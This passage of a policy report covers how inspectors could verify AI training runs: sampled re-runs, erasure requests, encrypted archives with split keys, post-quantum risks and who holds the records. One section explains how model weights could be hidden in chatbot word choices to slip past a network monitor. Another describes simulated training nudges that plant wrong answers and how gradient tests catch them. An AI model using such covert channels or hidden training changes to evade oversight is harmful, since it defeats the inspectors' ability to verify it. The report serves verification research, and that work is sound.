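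In the worked example, suppose the sample contains 300 of the 1,000 segments. If 1% of the segments (ten) are false, the formula gives a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The formula allows the same segment to be drawn more than once. Drawing without repeats raises the chance to 97%, because the chance of missing all ten false segments is 700/1,000 × 699/999 × … × 691/991, or 2.8%.

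Keeping a random 30% of the segments requires keeping about 51% of the checkpoints, because each segment needs the checkpoint at its start and the one at its end. The developer can delete a checkpoint only if neither adjacent segment was drawn, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. About 510 checkpoints therefore remain, or 3.6 petabytes, along with 40 terabytes of tokens. Dropping the optimizer state from the 210 or so checkpoints that serve only as end points would shrink the archive to about 2.5 petabytes, but the inspector could then confirm only the weights at those points.

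Keeping only fingerprints and a random sample protects the people in the data better than it protects the developer. It removes 70 per cent of the text and most of the personal details. But a thief needs only one late checkpoint to steal the model, and a sample of 300 segments would almost certainly include at least one of the last ten checkpoints. That sample therefore needs nearly the same security as the complete archive. A sample of five segments would need about ten checkpoints, few of them likely to come from the end of the run. It would still catch a developer that had falsified half its segments.

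If the rules fix the sample at 300 segments and the choices are announced day by day, a developer that has already seen 300 picks knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently whether to check each segment. With a 30% chance each time, the total would usually fall between 270 and 330, and the last segment would be as risky to falsify as the first.

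The segments must also belong to one continuous run, or a developer could commit to genuine segments from one model and release another. Su and colleagues prevent this by using the same committed file as the end of one segment and the start of the next, and by requiring the last file to match the finished model. An inspector can check the whole chain from the hashes alone, including the parts whose files no longer exist.

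The 95% or 97% is the chance that the sample contains a false segment. To find it, an inspector still has to re-run the sample, and few will have a thousand chips to spare for most of a year. An inspector who re-ran 30 of the 300 segments would have only a 26% chance of catching the same falsehood. A large sample mainly gives later inspectors a choice of what to test.

### When someone's data has to be erased

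Erasure requests can make both remedies fail. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a segment in the worked example contains about 33 million documents. A developer that has to erase one document in ten million deletes about 3,300 from the whole run, or 3.3 per segment on average. Because the deletions fall at random, only about 4% of segments (e⁻³·³) lose no documents, and an inspector can repeat only those segments exactly.

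About 11 of the 300 segments in the random sample would still be complete. An inspector who insisted on complete segments would then have about a 10% chance of catching a run with 1% false segments, compared with 95% if all 300 were complete.

Shorter segments would lose much less.

| Steps per segment | Documents per segment | Segments untouched by erasure | Checkpoints for the whole run | Operations to re-run one segment |
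| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 33 million | 4% | 7 petabytes | 10²³ |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 72% | 70 petabytes | 10²² |
| 10 | 330,000 | 97% | 700 petabytes | 10²¹ |
| 1 | 33,000 | 99.7% | 7 exabytes | 10²⁰ |

The saving in re-running is just as large. Re-running 300 single steps would take 3×10²² operations, which a thousand chips could finish in under nine hours. It would also be almost as good at detecting widespread cheating. If a stretch of 1,000 steps is false, 300 random steps have a 26% chance of hitting it, compared with 30% for 300 random segments of 1,000 steps. The loss of evidence is serious only when the cheating fits inside a single step, because the chance of finding it then falls to 0.03%.

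Storage makes it hard to let a later draw choose any single step, because the developer would have to write a 7-terabyte checkpoint every two and a half seconds and keep each one until the draw. Choosing among segments of 100 steps would be more manageable. With a daily draw, the developer would need about 2.4 petabytes of temporary space, in addition to the space for segments it had already set aside.

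Choi and colleagues mention another possibility, in which the inspector picks an ordinary segment and the developer re-runs it on its own chips, saving checkpoints at much closer intervals. The inspector then repeats only a few of these short intervals. Doing this for 29 segments would add about 3% to the compute of the original run. The developer would have to do the re-runs before the erasure requests arrived, but could afterwards keep a handful of single steps and delete the rest. The inspector would also need to compare the size of all the steps, so that a dishonest developer could not hide one large jump in a place nobody tested.

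The inspector could instead accept segments with a few missing documents and allow for the difference. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how to re-run training with gaps. The system records the document order, random seeds and learning rate during training. In the re-run, it replaces each erased document with a dummy text that has no weight, so every other document keeps its original position. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, a re-run with a random 5% of the data removed matched a separate run without those documents bit for bit.

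That result is a different model from the one the developer trained, so it won't match the committed checkpoint. The inspector has to decide whether the gap is small enough for three missing documents to explain. Nobody appears to have measured how large the gap would be in a model of this size. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters, their test could detect a change to a single token, and the difference was on average about 700 times the permitted limit. Their batches were far smaller than 33.3 million tokens, so one token mattered much more, but the result suggests that a strict test could fail an honest developer for obeying a privacy law.

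Under a looser limit, a swapped document passes as easily as a missing one. This hardly matters for a compute audit, because three documents in 33 million make no difference to the total. It does matter if the claim is about the data, because the few documents in dispute might be the ones the developer says it erased.

Hashing each document separately, as Berghoff proposes, recovers some of that evidence. When the developer erases a document, it also deletes the document's salt but leaves the hash in the tree. The inspector can then confirm that all the remaining documents are the originals and count the erased ones. Genuine erasure requests should remove about three documents from each segment, so a segment missing 3,000 would need explaining. The hashes for the whole run would take up about a terabyte. They are also closer to being personal data than hashes of large files are.

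The simplest precaution is speed. If the inspector draws and re-runs the segments within weeks, few requests will have arrived.

### What a re-run establishes

A successful re-run confirms how many operations a segment took. How much more it proves depends on the precision of the comparison.

Choi and colleagues tried to catch several kinds of false training transcript while re-running as little of the training as possible. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They noticed that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data the transcript lists just before it, the developer probably didn't train on that data. The test caught transcripts that joined two different runs together and transcripts with invented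 checkpoints in the middle. It worked with 1% of the data and, together with the check on the seed, used about 1.3% of the original compute.

In the worked example, 1% of the data would be 1.3 terabytes instead of 133. An inspector using this test would expose far fewer people's details but would still need the checkpoints.

The test can't detect data that the developer used but left out of the record, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Re-running did detect such data when Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment. The re-run ended measurably further from the recorded checkpoint than honest repetitions did. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected, since the inspector would be unlikely to choose those segments.

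Hardware noise limits all such comparisons, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently. Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so that a perfect re-run scores 0 and a segment with no training scores 1. They set the limit from the inspector's own honest runs. For one type of network, noise pushed the limit as high as 0.84. One false segment passed with a score of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65, because the developer had really done the first 35 of its 50 steps.

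Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights, which gives a sharper test. The inspector re-runs the segment, then calculates the gradient at both the recorded and recomputed end points. The test uses the whole spread of differences between the two gradients, because an average could hide a large change in a few places. They set the limits using honest runs on ten types of chip from Nvidia and AMD.

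They then simulated a cheat who adds small nudges during training to make the finished model give particular wrong answers. On the language model with 4 billion parameters, with segments of 2,000 steps, a simple test of the distance between the weights let the cheat succeed every time, while the gradient test always stopped it. With segments of a single step, both tests stopped the cheat on that model. An inspector who has to rely on the distance test therefore has another reason to prefer short segments. The nudges would not change a compute total, so this matters mainly for claims about how the developer trained the model.

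In a modeled training run of one million steps, having a committee of five inspectors re-run 5% of the training added 14.3% to the compute cost. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. These figures come from training a part of the model with only 25 million parameters, using a simple optimizer that needs no saved state. A full training run would need far more space for each checkpoint.

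The test wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments, or up to 1.1% when Su and colleagues reused limits set on a different dataset. Even at these low rates, a false rejection becomes likely when an inspector re-runs many segments. At 0.5%, an honest developer would have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 segments, compared with about 2.5% in five. A rule should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to repeat the segment on other hardware, not yet as proof of cheating.

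If re-running were exact, the inspector would need no tolerance. The developer could keep the checkpoint at the start of each segment and only a hash of the one at the end, which would reduce the sample of 300 segments to 2.1 petabytes. X achieved exact repetition, but on a single chip with fixed software. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes the calculations of a large commercial model repeatable with little loss of speed. It is still unclear whether training on 100,000 chips can be made exact, so a law should not depend on it.

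Researchers have fooled proof-of-learning schemes, and none of these refinements adds a formal guarantee. Re-running makes a false transcript expensive and risky to produce, which may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose. A government would want more evidence if it suspected another government of cheating.

### Runs that nobody declared

None of these methods can detect a training run that the developer never declared. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible companies start publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledged that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

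The network device of Cankaya and colleagues narrows this gap a little. It can't detect a secret run inside the data centre, but it makes the resulting model harder to get out. The developer would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic, for example in the choice of words in a chatbot's answers. Even when inspectors re-run the answers, hardware noise leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could send out 40 megabits a second, enough for a one-terabyte model in under three days. Being able to reproduce the answers exactly would close most of this channel. The device doesn't help if the developer uses the model only inside the data centre, or if the chips are in a building that the inspector doesn't know exists.

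To find those chips, Shavit proposes an international register that tracks each one from the factory to its owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, few enough for inspectors to count the chips at the source. Owners would report sales and losses, and inspectors would confirm the entries by visiting a random selection of chips. The register would be incomplete from the start, because companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of such chips by 2023, and governments may never locate them all.

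## Encrypting the records and dividing control of the keys

Early inspection and random sampling still leave sensitive files in storage for weeks or longer. Encryption limits what a thief gains by copying those files. Unlike deletion, it keeps the evidence, because an inspector who gets the key can still re-run any segment. The developer has to guard a few kilobytes of keys as well as petabytes of files, and although keys are easier to guard than checkpoints, they are also much easier to lose.

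### Building the archive

The developer first adds each file's hash to its commitment, then encrypts the file with a random 256-bit data key. Each class of record gets a new data key for each period. For checkpoints and token data, the natural period is one segment, so that the key to one segment doesn't decrypt the next. In the worked example, using one key for each checkpoint, each data segment and each day's logs and accounts requires just over 2,000 keys, which take up about 66 kilobytes. The usual cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), would have to process about 2.8 gigabytes a second to keep up with a new 7-terabyte checkpoint every 42 minutes, which a few processor cores can manage.

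A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, then encrypts, or "wraps", each data key with a master key. The software erases the unwrapped data key, and the developer puts the files on write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete them before a set date. The wrapped keys go in a separate store that allows deletion.

Anyone who wants to read a file has to request that the module unwrap the file's data key, and the module logs who made the request, for which file and when. A copy of each log entry should go straight to someone outside the company, so that an administrator can't delete the original without being noticed.

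### What encryption protects against

| Event | Does encryption help? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of disks or tapes | Yes | The thief has the files without the keys |
| A curious custodian | Yes | The custodian stores files it can't read |
| An insider authorised to use the key | No | The module unwraps keys for anyone with permission |
| A court order | Seldom | The court can order whoever controls the key to decrypt |
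| A break-in during a re-run | No | The chips need the data and weights in readable form |
| Sabotage | No | An attacker can destroy files without reading them |

Encryption alone would not have stopped an insider like Linwei Ding. It also doesn't protect records while they are decrypted for an inspection. In the worked example, re-running one segment keeps a checkpoint and 133 gigabytes of text readable on a thousand chips for more than a day.

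A custodian can also see how large the encrypted files are and when they arrive. Dividing the size of a 7-terabyte checkpoint by the usual 14 bytes per parameter would show that the model had 5×10¹¹ parameters, and the arrival times would show how fast training was going. Padding every checkpoint to 10 terabytes would hide the parameter count but require 43% more storage. Sending all the files in one delivery after the run would hide the pace of training.

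### Splitting the master key

If one person controls a master key, one mistake can leak or lose it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Three points determine a parabola. To let any three of five holders rebuild a key, the module hides the key at the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the curve:

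f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² (mod p)

Here s is the key, a₁ and a₂ are random numbers, p is a prime number larger than any possible key, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. Suppose s = 42, a₁ = 17, a₂ = 9, and p = 101.

| Holder (x) | 42 + 17x + 9x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 101) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68 | 68 |
| 2 | 112 | 11 |
| 3 | 174 | 73 |
| 4 | 254 | 52 |
| 5 | 352 | 49 |

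Because f is a parabola, holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute s as 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This is 204 − 33 + 73 = 244, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Without a third share, holders 1 and 2 can work out only that s = 171 + f(3), mod 101. The third share, f(3), could be any number from 0 to 100, and each value gives a different key, so all 101 keys remain equally likely. More computing power would not help them, because their two shares contain no information about the key. A real master key has 256 bits, and each share is about as long as the key.

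To open part of the archive, three holders enter their shares into a hardware module, which rebuilds the master key internally. The module unwraps only the data keys named in the request, then erases the master key. If the holders rebuilt the master key on an ordinary laptop, whoever controlled the laptop could decrypt the whole archive.

### How much safer a split key is

Suppose that, over the life of the archive, each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of losing the share, independently of the others. A three-of-five key leaks if at least three holders are compromised:

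10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The records become unreadable if at least three shares are lost. The same calculation with 10% instead of 5% puts the probability of this at about 0.9%. Other arrangements reduce one risk but increase the other.

| Holders needed | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that the records become unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
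| 1 of 5 (everyone has the key) | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The holders can reduce the chance of a leak further by replacing their shares every year. They add a new random parabola that passes through the origin, which changes every share but not the key, and then destroy the old shares. A thief then needs three shares from the same year. If the 5% is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of a leak falls from 0.12% to about 0.001%.

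These figures depend on the holders being independent, which is doubtful. The five might be the developer, the regulator, an audit firm, a university and a trustee in another country. The developer may be paying the audit firm and funding research at the university. All five may have bought the same brand of hardware module, with the same flaw. If the developer, the auditor and the university are in one country, its government could order all three to hand over their shares. A 1% chance that some event exposes three holders at once would raise the chance of a leak to 1.1%, almost ten times the calculated figure.

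The 5% figure also assumes a moderately capable attacker. An intelligence service with a 50% chance of compromising any given holder would have a 50% chance of getting a three-of-five key, the same as if there were only one holder. For a stronger attacker, splitting the key makes it easier to get. A university office that keeps its share in a filing cabinet adds little protection to an archive that needs to withstand a state, so every holder needs security close to that of the archive.

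Splitting the key also affects who can resist a demand for the records. A developer with one share can't decrypt the archive alone, whether for its own staff or for a litigant. But American courts can require a company to produce material under its control, so a developer that could instruct two of the other holders to use their shares might still have to produce the records. A written rule that the holders act only on specified requests would strengthen the developer's argument that it lacks control, though a court could still order the holders to cooperate.

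### How encryption can destroy evidence

Well-encrypted files look like random noise, so a custodian can't tell them apart. A developer could deposit seven petabytes of noise instead of the real records, and the custodian wouldn't notice until an inspector tried to open a file, perhaps years later.

The hashes in the developer's commitment help, because a decrypted file has to match one of them. The custodian should also record a hash of each encrypted file on arrival, to show later that nobody has replaced it. But checking a file against the developer's commitment requires decrypting it, so someone has to check a random selection at the time of deposit. As with re-runs, 29 files would usually be enough to expose a deposit in which a tenth of the files were rubbish. Hashing 29 checkpoints would take about an hour on a single programmable chip.

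A match shows only that the developer deposited the file it committed to, and that file could be meaningless data. A quick further test is to load the checkpoint, measure its loss on a batch of text and compare the result with the log. Random noise would fail this test, but detecting a carefully forged transcript requires a re-run.

AES-GCM, the most common cipher mode, detects tampering by outsiders, but someone who chooses the keys can construct a file that decrypts without error to different contents under two different keys. A dishonest developer could later choose which key to produce. Committing to a hash of each data key, along with the hash of the file, prevents this.

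The shares also need checking, because a faulty or compromised module could issue five shares that don't all lie on one parabola. Five holders can form ten groups of three, and on the first day each group should rebuild the key inside a module and use it to open a test file.

Honest developers can also lose evidence. A damaged bit usually spoils only a small part of an ordinary file, but software that checks encrypted data for tampering rejects the entire encrypted unit. AES-GCM can't encrypt more than about 64 gibibytes as one message, so the developer has to divide larger checkpoints anyway, and pieces of about a megabyte would keep the damage small. After several years, even a readable checkpoint may be useless without the software that loads it. The developer should store that software with the files, and the holders should open and load a randomly chosen checkpoint once a year. This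 yearly test would also help them discover a missing key share early, while the other four holders can still issue a new one. If three shares were lost before anyone noticed, nobody could decrypt the archive.

A developer facing an awkward audit might also destroy a key deliberately. Erasing a 32-byte key takes an instant and looks much like an accident, whereas erasing seven petabytes of records takes planning. Write-once storage doesn't prevent this, because the encrypted files would survive but nobody could read them. With a three-of-five split, the developer would need two other holders to destroy their shares as well. The rules should still penalize an unreadable archive as heavily as a missing one, or developers could avoid the full penalty by destroying the key.

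### Deleting records by destroying keys

Legitimate deletion can work the same way. When a retention period ends, the holders destroy their shares of the master key, which makes every copy of the encrypted files unreadable at once, including copies on write-once disks and forgotten tapes. The developer should therefore use a separate master key for each expiry date. In the schedule suggested earlier, one key would cover the checkpoints, data and settings, which are kept for at most twelve months, and another would cover the cluster accounts, which are kept for three years.

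The developer can make individual files unreadable by deleting their wrapped data keys, provided the keys are on storage that allows deletion. If an inspector has picked 300 of 1,000 segments, the developer can delete the wrapped keys to the other 700 and leave the files where they are. If each wrapped key were stored beside its file on write-once storage, nobody could delete it, and the master key could still be used to unwrap it and decrypt the file.

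Erasure requests are easier to carry out if each document has its own key. The developer can then answer a request by deleting that document's key and salt. If all the documents in a segment shared one key, the developer would have to decrypt 133 gigabytes to remove a single page, encrypt the rest again and store a second copy. The worked example has about 33 billion documents of 1,000 tokens, so separate keys would take up about a terabyte, less than 1% of the size of the text. Calculating all the document keys from one master key would save the terabyte, but anyone with the master key could then recalculate the deleted ones.

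Backups are the usual reason this kind of deletion fails. If the developer backs up its key store every week and keeps each backup for 90 days, a deleted key survives for up to 90 days. Cloud services may make other copies that the engineers have forgotten. A hardware module can have a backup module that holds the same master key. Deleting the keys also has no effect on readable copies that an engineer or inspector made earlier.

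Protecting keys against loss makes them harder to destroy. In a three-of-five split, at least three holders must destroy every copy of their shares. If each holder has a 10% chance of keeping a stray copy, the key has a 0.9% chance of surviving. In a two-of-five split, which looked much safer against loss, that chance is 8%. Each holder should sign a certificate of destruction, although a certificate can't prove that no copy exists.

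### The case against key escrow

Placing keys with third parties who release them only on agreed conditions is a form of key escrow, which has a bad reputation among cryptographers. In the 1990s, the US government wanted a way to recover the keys to encrypted communications. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Hal Abelson and ten other specialists, criticized the idea. When governments revived it, the same eleven specialists and four others criticized it again in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015).

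Both papers argue that adding another way to read messages gives attackers another way to steal them, and that a store of many people's keys is an exceptionally attractive target. They also argue that probably nobody could run such a system safely at the required scale. In 1997 the government wanted access within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. The system would have had to verify requests from thousands of police agencies about millions of users. By 2015 many messaging services had adopted forward secrecy, which escrow would have required them to give up. With forward secrecy, software deletes the key to each conversation almost immediately, so that a later break-in can't expose old messages.

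These fears have good precedents. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping function built into Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

Much of this argument is weaker for a sealed archive of training records. The developer wants the files to stay readable, so there is no forward secrecy to lose. The 1997 paper itself notes that companies have good reasons to recover keys to stored data but little reason to recover keys to communications. Inspections also involve a few dozen developers at most, happen a few times a year, and can wait a week while the key holders check a request that the developer already knows about.

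Concentrating the keys is still dangerous, because a regulator that held them for every leading developer's archive would be one of the most valuable targets in the world. Splitting each key helps only if the same three institutions don't hold shares for every developer. The objection about governments also still applies, because once one country has a legal route to the keys, others can demand the same. If an archive includes users' conversations, a government that could not order a live tap on a chatbot might ask for the stored copy instead. Those records are communications, so the cryptographers' case applies to them almost as strongly as it did originally, which is a reason to leave conversations out of the archive or delete them first.

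### Files stolen now and read later

A thief can also copy encrypted files today and wait for a way to read them, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-making and code-breaking agency, says adversaries are already doing this. The thief can keep the copies after the retention period ends. If the thief also took the wrapped keys and later gains a way to unwrap them, destroying the master key in the meantime won't protect the stolen records.

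If a recipe loses half its value each year, as assumed earlier, one decrypted in year ten would have lost 99.9% of its value. The lasting danger is therefore to the people whose information is in the data.

AES itself should remain secure as computers improve. The best known general attack by a quantum computer would reduce the strength of a 256-bit key to that of a 128-bit key, which is still too strong to break. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, plans to keep approving ciphers of this kind with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers, according to a March presentation by its cryptographer Regenscheid (2026).

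AI has made some progress against AES, but not enough to threaten records encrypted with it. An Anthropic model sped up a known attack on a weakened form of AES-128 by 200 to 800 times, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling (AES-256 has 14) and still needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data.

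Public-key encryption, which lets people send each other keys without first sharing a secret, is the weaker part of most systems. A developer might use it to send data keys to a distant custodian. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one yet. NIST's October report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), sets out the replacement of these methods. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). An archive sealed in 2027 and kept for ten years would still be in storage after both dates.

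Federal agencies have to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030. NIST wants them to start with data that is especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). An archive of training records meets both criteria.

#### The results of late 2026

NIST's main replacement for key exchange is ML-KEM, which relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a faster way for a quantum computer to attack the type of lattice that ML-KEM uses. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component of the lattice. Cryptographers had expected the running time to grow much faster.

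The new attack has had no practical effect so far. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that using it to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. ML-KEM's stronger versions add components but keep n at 256, so the new growth rate doesn't directly apply to them. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will ever threaten the standard.

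A second discovery may matter more for existing archives. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses separately and that NIST's new standards did not share them. The companies are withholding the methods and said they would move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

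Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. The advice to adopt the new standards suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods those standards replace. In the same week, Google announced, without explaining why, that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve, from 15 March 2027. None of this proves that elliptic curves are broken, but someone encrypting an archive this month would be unwise to rely on them alone to protect it for ten years.

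#### What this means for the archive

The safest course is to keep public-key encryption out of the archive. The hardware module can wrap the data keys with AES-256, and the five holders can collect their shares in person. Shamir's method doesn't depend on any unsolved mathematical problem, so no future discovery would let someone rebuild a key from two shares. A thief who had copied the archive and the wrapped keys would have to break AES-256.

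When keys must travel over a network, the panel advises using the highest security level available and combining methods with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break all of them. Combining methods is already routine on the web. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large network company, uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older method. Such a pair protects against quantum computers only as long as ML-KEM remains unbroken. NIST has also chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of the lattices behind ML-KEM, and a developer could add it once the standard is ready.

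The archive should also let the developer replace a cryptographic method that fails, a property that NIST (2025) calls crypto agility. Because the archive uses separate data keys, the holders would need to re-wrap only 66 kilobytes of keys if the wrapping method failed. If AES failed, the developer would have to encrypt all seven petabytes again, which would take about a month at the speed of the original run. Neither repair would protect copies that a thief already had.

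If someone learns in 2034 to forge an old type of digital signature, a commitment signed that way in 2027 becomes weak evidence, because the forger could have signed and backdated it. Either of two measures preserves the proof: adding a new signature and timestamp before the old method fails, or having the regulator hold a copy of the original hash from 2027 onward.

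## Choosing who holds the records and how they are inspected

The encrypted archive needs a holder to store it and someone to open it for inspections. The holder could be the developer, the cloud company that rents chips to the developer, a paid custodian, the regulator, or the developer and regulator together, at a site they run jointly.

| Holder | Who could alter or destroy the records | Who could leak them | Who could force the holder to open them |
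| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Its staff, and any AI agents with access to its systems | Staff and intruders | Courts, people suing it, its government |
| Cloud provider | The developer, through its account, and the provider's administrators | Staff of either company, and intruders | The same, plus the provider's government |
| Paid custodian | The custodian's staff | The custodian's staff and intruders | Courts and governments where the custodian operates |
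| Regulator | Officials | Officials and intruders, perhaps for several developers at once | Courts, legislators, other agencies |
| Jointly run site | Neither side alone, if both guard it | Anyone who gets past both sides' guards | The government of the country where it stands |

Alteration is the easiest problem to manage, because a regulator that already has hashes of the records would notice a changed file. Leaks are harder to manage, because the developer has the records in any case and every other arrangement gives more people access to them.

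Moving the records abroad gives limited protection against legal compulsion. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data it stores in another country. A holder without the key can hand over only encrypted files, which is the main reason to split the key among several parties.

A cloud provider bills the developer for chips, so it has its own record of how many the developer used and for how long. That record is more useful to a compute audit than a copy of the archive, and an inspector could compare it with the developer's accounts without anyone creating a new sensitive file. The provider may have its own interest in the result, though. Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic and own part of it, and Google also trains competing models. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, there is no separate provider whose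 records an inspector could check.

### Outside access to brokers' records

Since 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission has let American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and themselves, store their records electronically. Under its Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer that did so had to hire an outside firm that had access to its storage and promised regulators in writing to download the records if the broker-dealer failed to.

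Brokers complained that this arrangement "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats", and the SEC proposed replacing the outside firm with a senior officer of the broker. NCC Group, a security company with an escrow business, objected that regulators would lose an independent way to reach the records. The SEC (2022) decided to let brokers either use an outside firm or name an executive who has access to the records and takes personal responsibility for producing them. The executive can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists.

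Naming an executive to answer requests for records would help an AI regulator whose requests get lost inside a large company, but it would help little if the company wanted to hide a training run. Concealment is a smaller risk for regulators of brokers, because most trades also appear in the books of another firm or an exchange, while a training run has no counterparty that keeps its own record.

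The 2022 changes also dealt with custodians that can't read the records they store. A traditional custodian has to promise regulators true and complete copies of a broker's records. Cloud companies said they couldn't promise this because their customers encrypted the files and kept the keys. The SEC pointed out that a cloud company could still block access, so it accepted a narrower promise to help regulators as far as the company is able and not to impede them. The broker must be able to reach and decrypt the records without the cloud company's help.

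The narrower promise is a good model for storing encrypted checkpoints, but a cloud company that keeps it still can't open anything if the broker refuses to decrypt. For training records, the outside key holders would have to fill that gap.

The provider's promise also covers a trustee who winds up a failed broker. An AI retention law needs a similar rule, since a bankrupt developer's archive would be valuable to buyers, and the staff who understood it might already have left. The law should specify who takes over the duty to keep the records and stop a liquidator from selling the archive free of that duty.

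According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), brokers no longer have to use write-once storage. They can instead use a system that logs every change, with its time and author, and can recreate the original of any record that someone alters or deletes. Such a system would suit cluster accounts but would be a poor choice for training data, because a page that the developer had erased at someone's request would have to remain recoverable.

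### Source-code escrow

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Rule 17a-4 similarly once let a broker put file formats and source code in escrow instead of promising to give regulators the information needed to read its electronic records. The SEC proposed ending this in 2021, received no comments on the proposal, and removed the option the next year. The lack of comments suggests few brokers depended on it.

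Escrowed code often becomes outdated because the supplier keeps changing the product after making the deposit. A finished training run does not change, so its records suit escrow better than software does. But a deposit can also be unusable from the start. To check for this, a careful software customer pays the escrow agent to build the program from the deposited code. The equivalent check for training records would be to re-run a short part of the training when the developer makes the deposit.

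The conditions for release need as much care as the deposit. "Bankruptcy" is fairly easy to establish, but a "suspected breach" is likely to be disputed, and the agent will probably do nothing during the dispute. A better condition would be a signed order from a named body for specified segments, with a deadline for any objection.

### Documents that inspectors may read but not take

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with documents they can't take away. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, allows a state to show inspectors especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending a copy, as long as they can come back and look at it again.

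Inspectors can examine and seal a record without receiving a copy, as they did with one document in Iran. In 2005 Iran showed them 15 pages on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. Iran refused to provide a copy, but let the agency examine the pages again in January 2006 and put them under seal. The seal could show that nobody had changed the document, but not where it had come from. Iran finally supplied a copy in November 2007, and Pakistan later confirmed that it had an identical document.

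Inspectors who are only allowed to read a document can confirm what it contains, but may struggle to compare it with something held elsewhere. For computer files, hashes solve part of this problem. Two custodians can hash their files with the same salt and compare the results to learn whether the files are identical, without exchanging them. If someone had reformatted or slightly edited one of the files, the hashes would not match, and the inspectors would still need to see both versions.

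### Breaches at public bodies

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only strictly necessary data. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it.

Under the article, when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk AI systems, the technical documentation stays on their premises. Inspectors with security clearance can still demand immediate access or a copy. Private developers of general-purpose models have no equivalent right to keep their documentation on site.

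A regulator can be hacked even when it has a legal duty to protect its files. In 2016 a hacker got into EDGAR, the system through which American companies file their reports with the SEC. He took "test files", which companies could submit in advance to check that the system would accept the real filing. Some companies had put their unpublished earnings in them. According to the SEC (2019), traders used the information to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. Prosecutors said the hackers stole thousands of confidential filings (Fortune, 2019).

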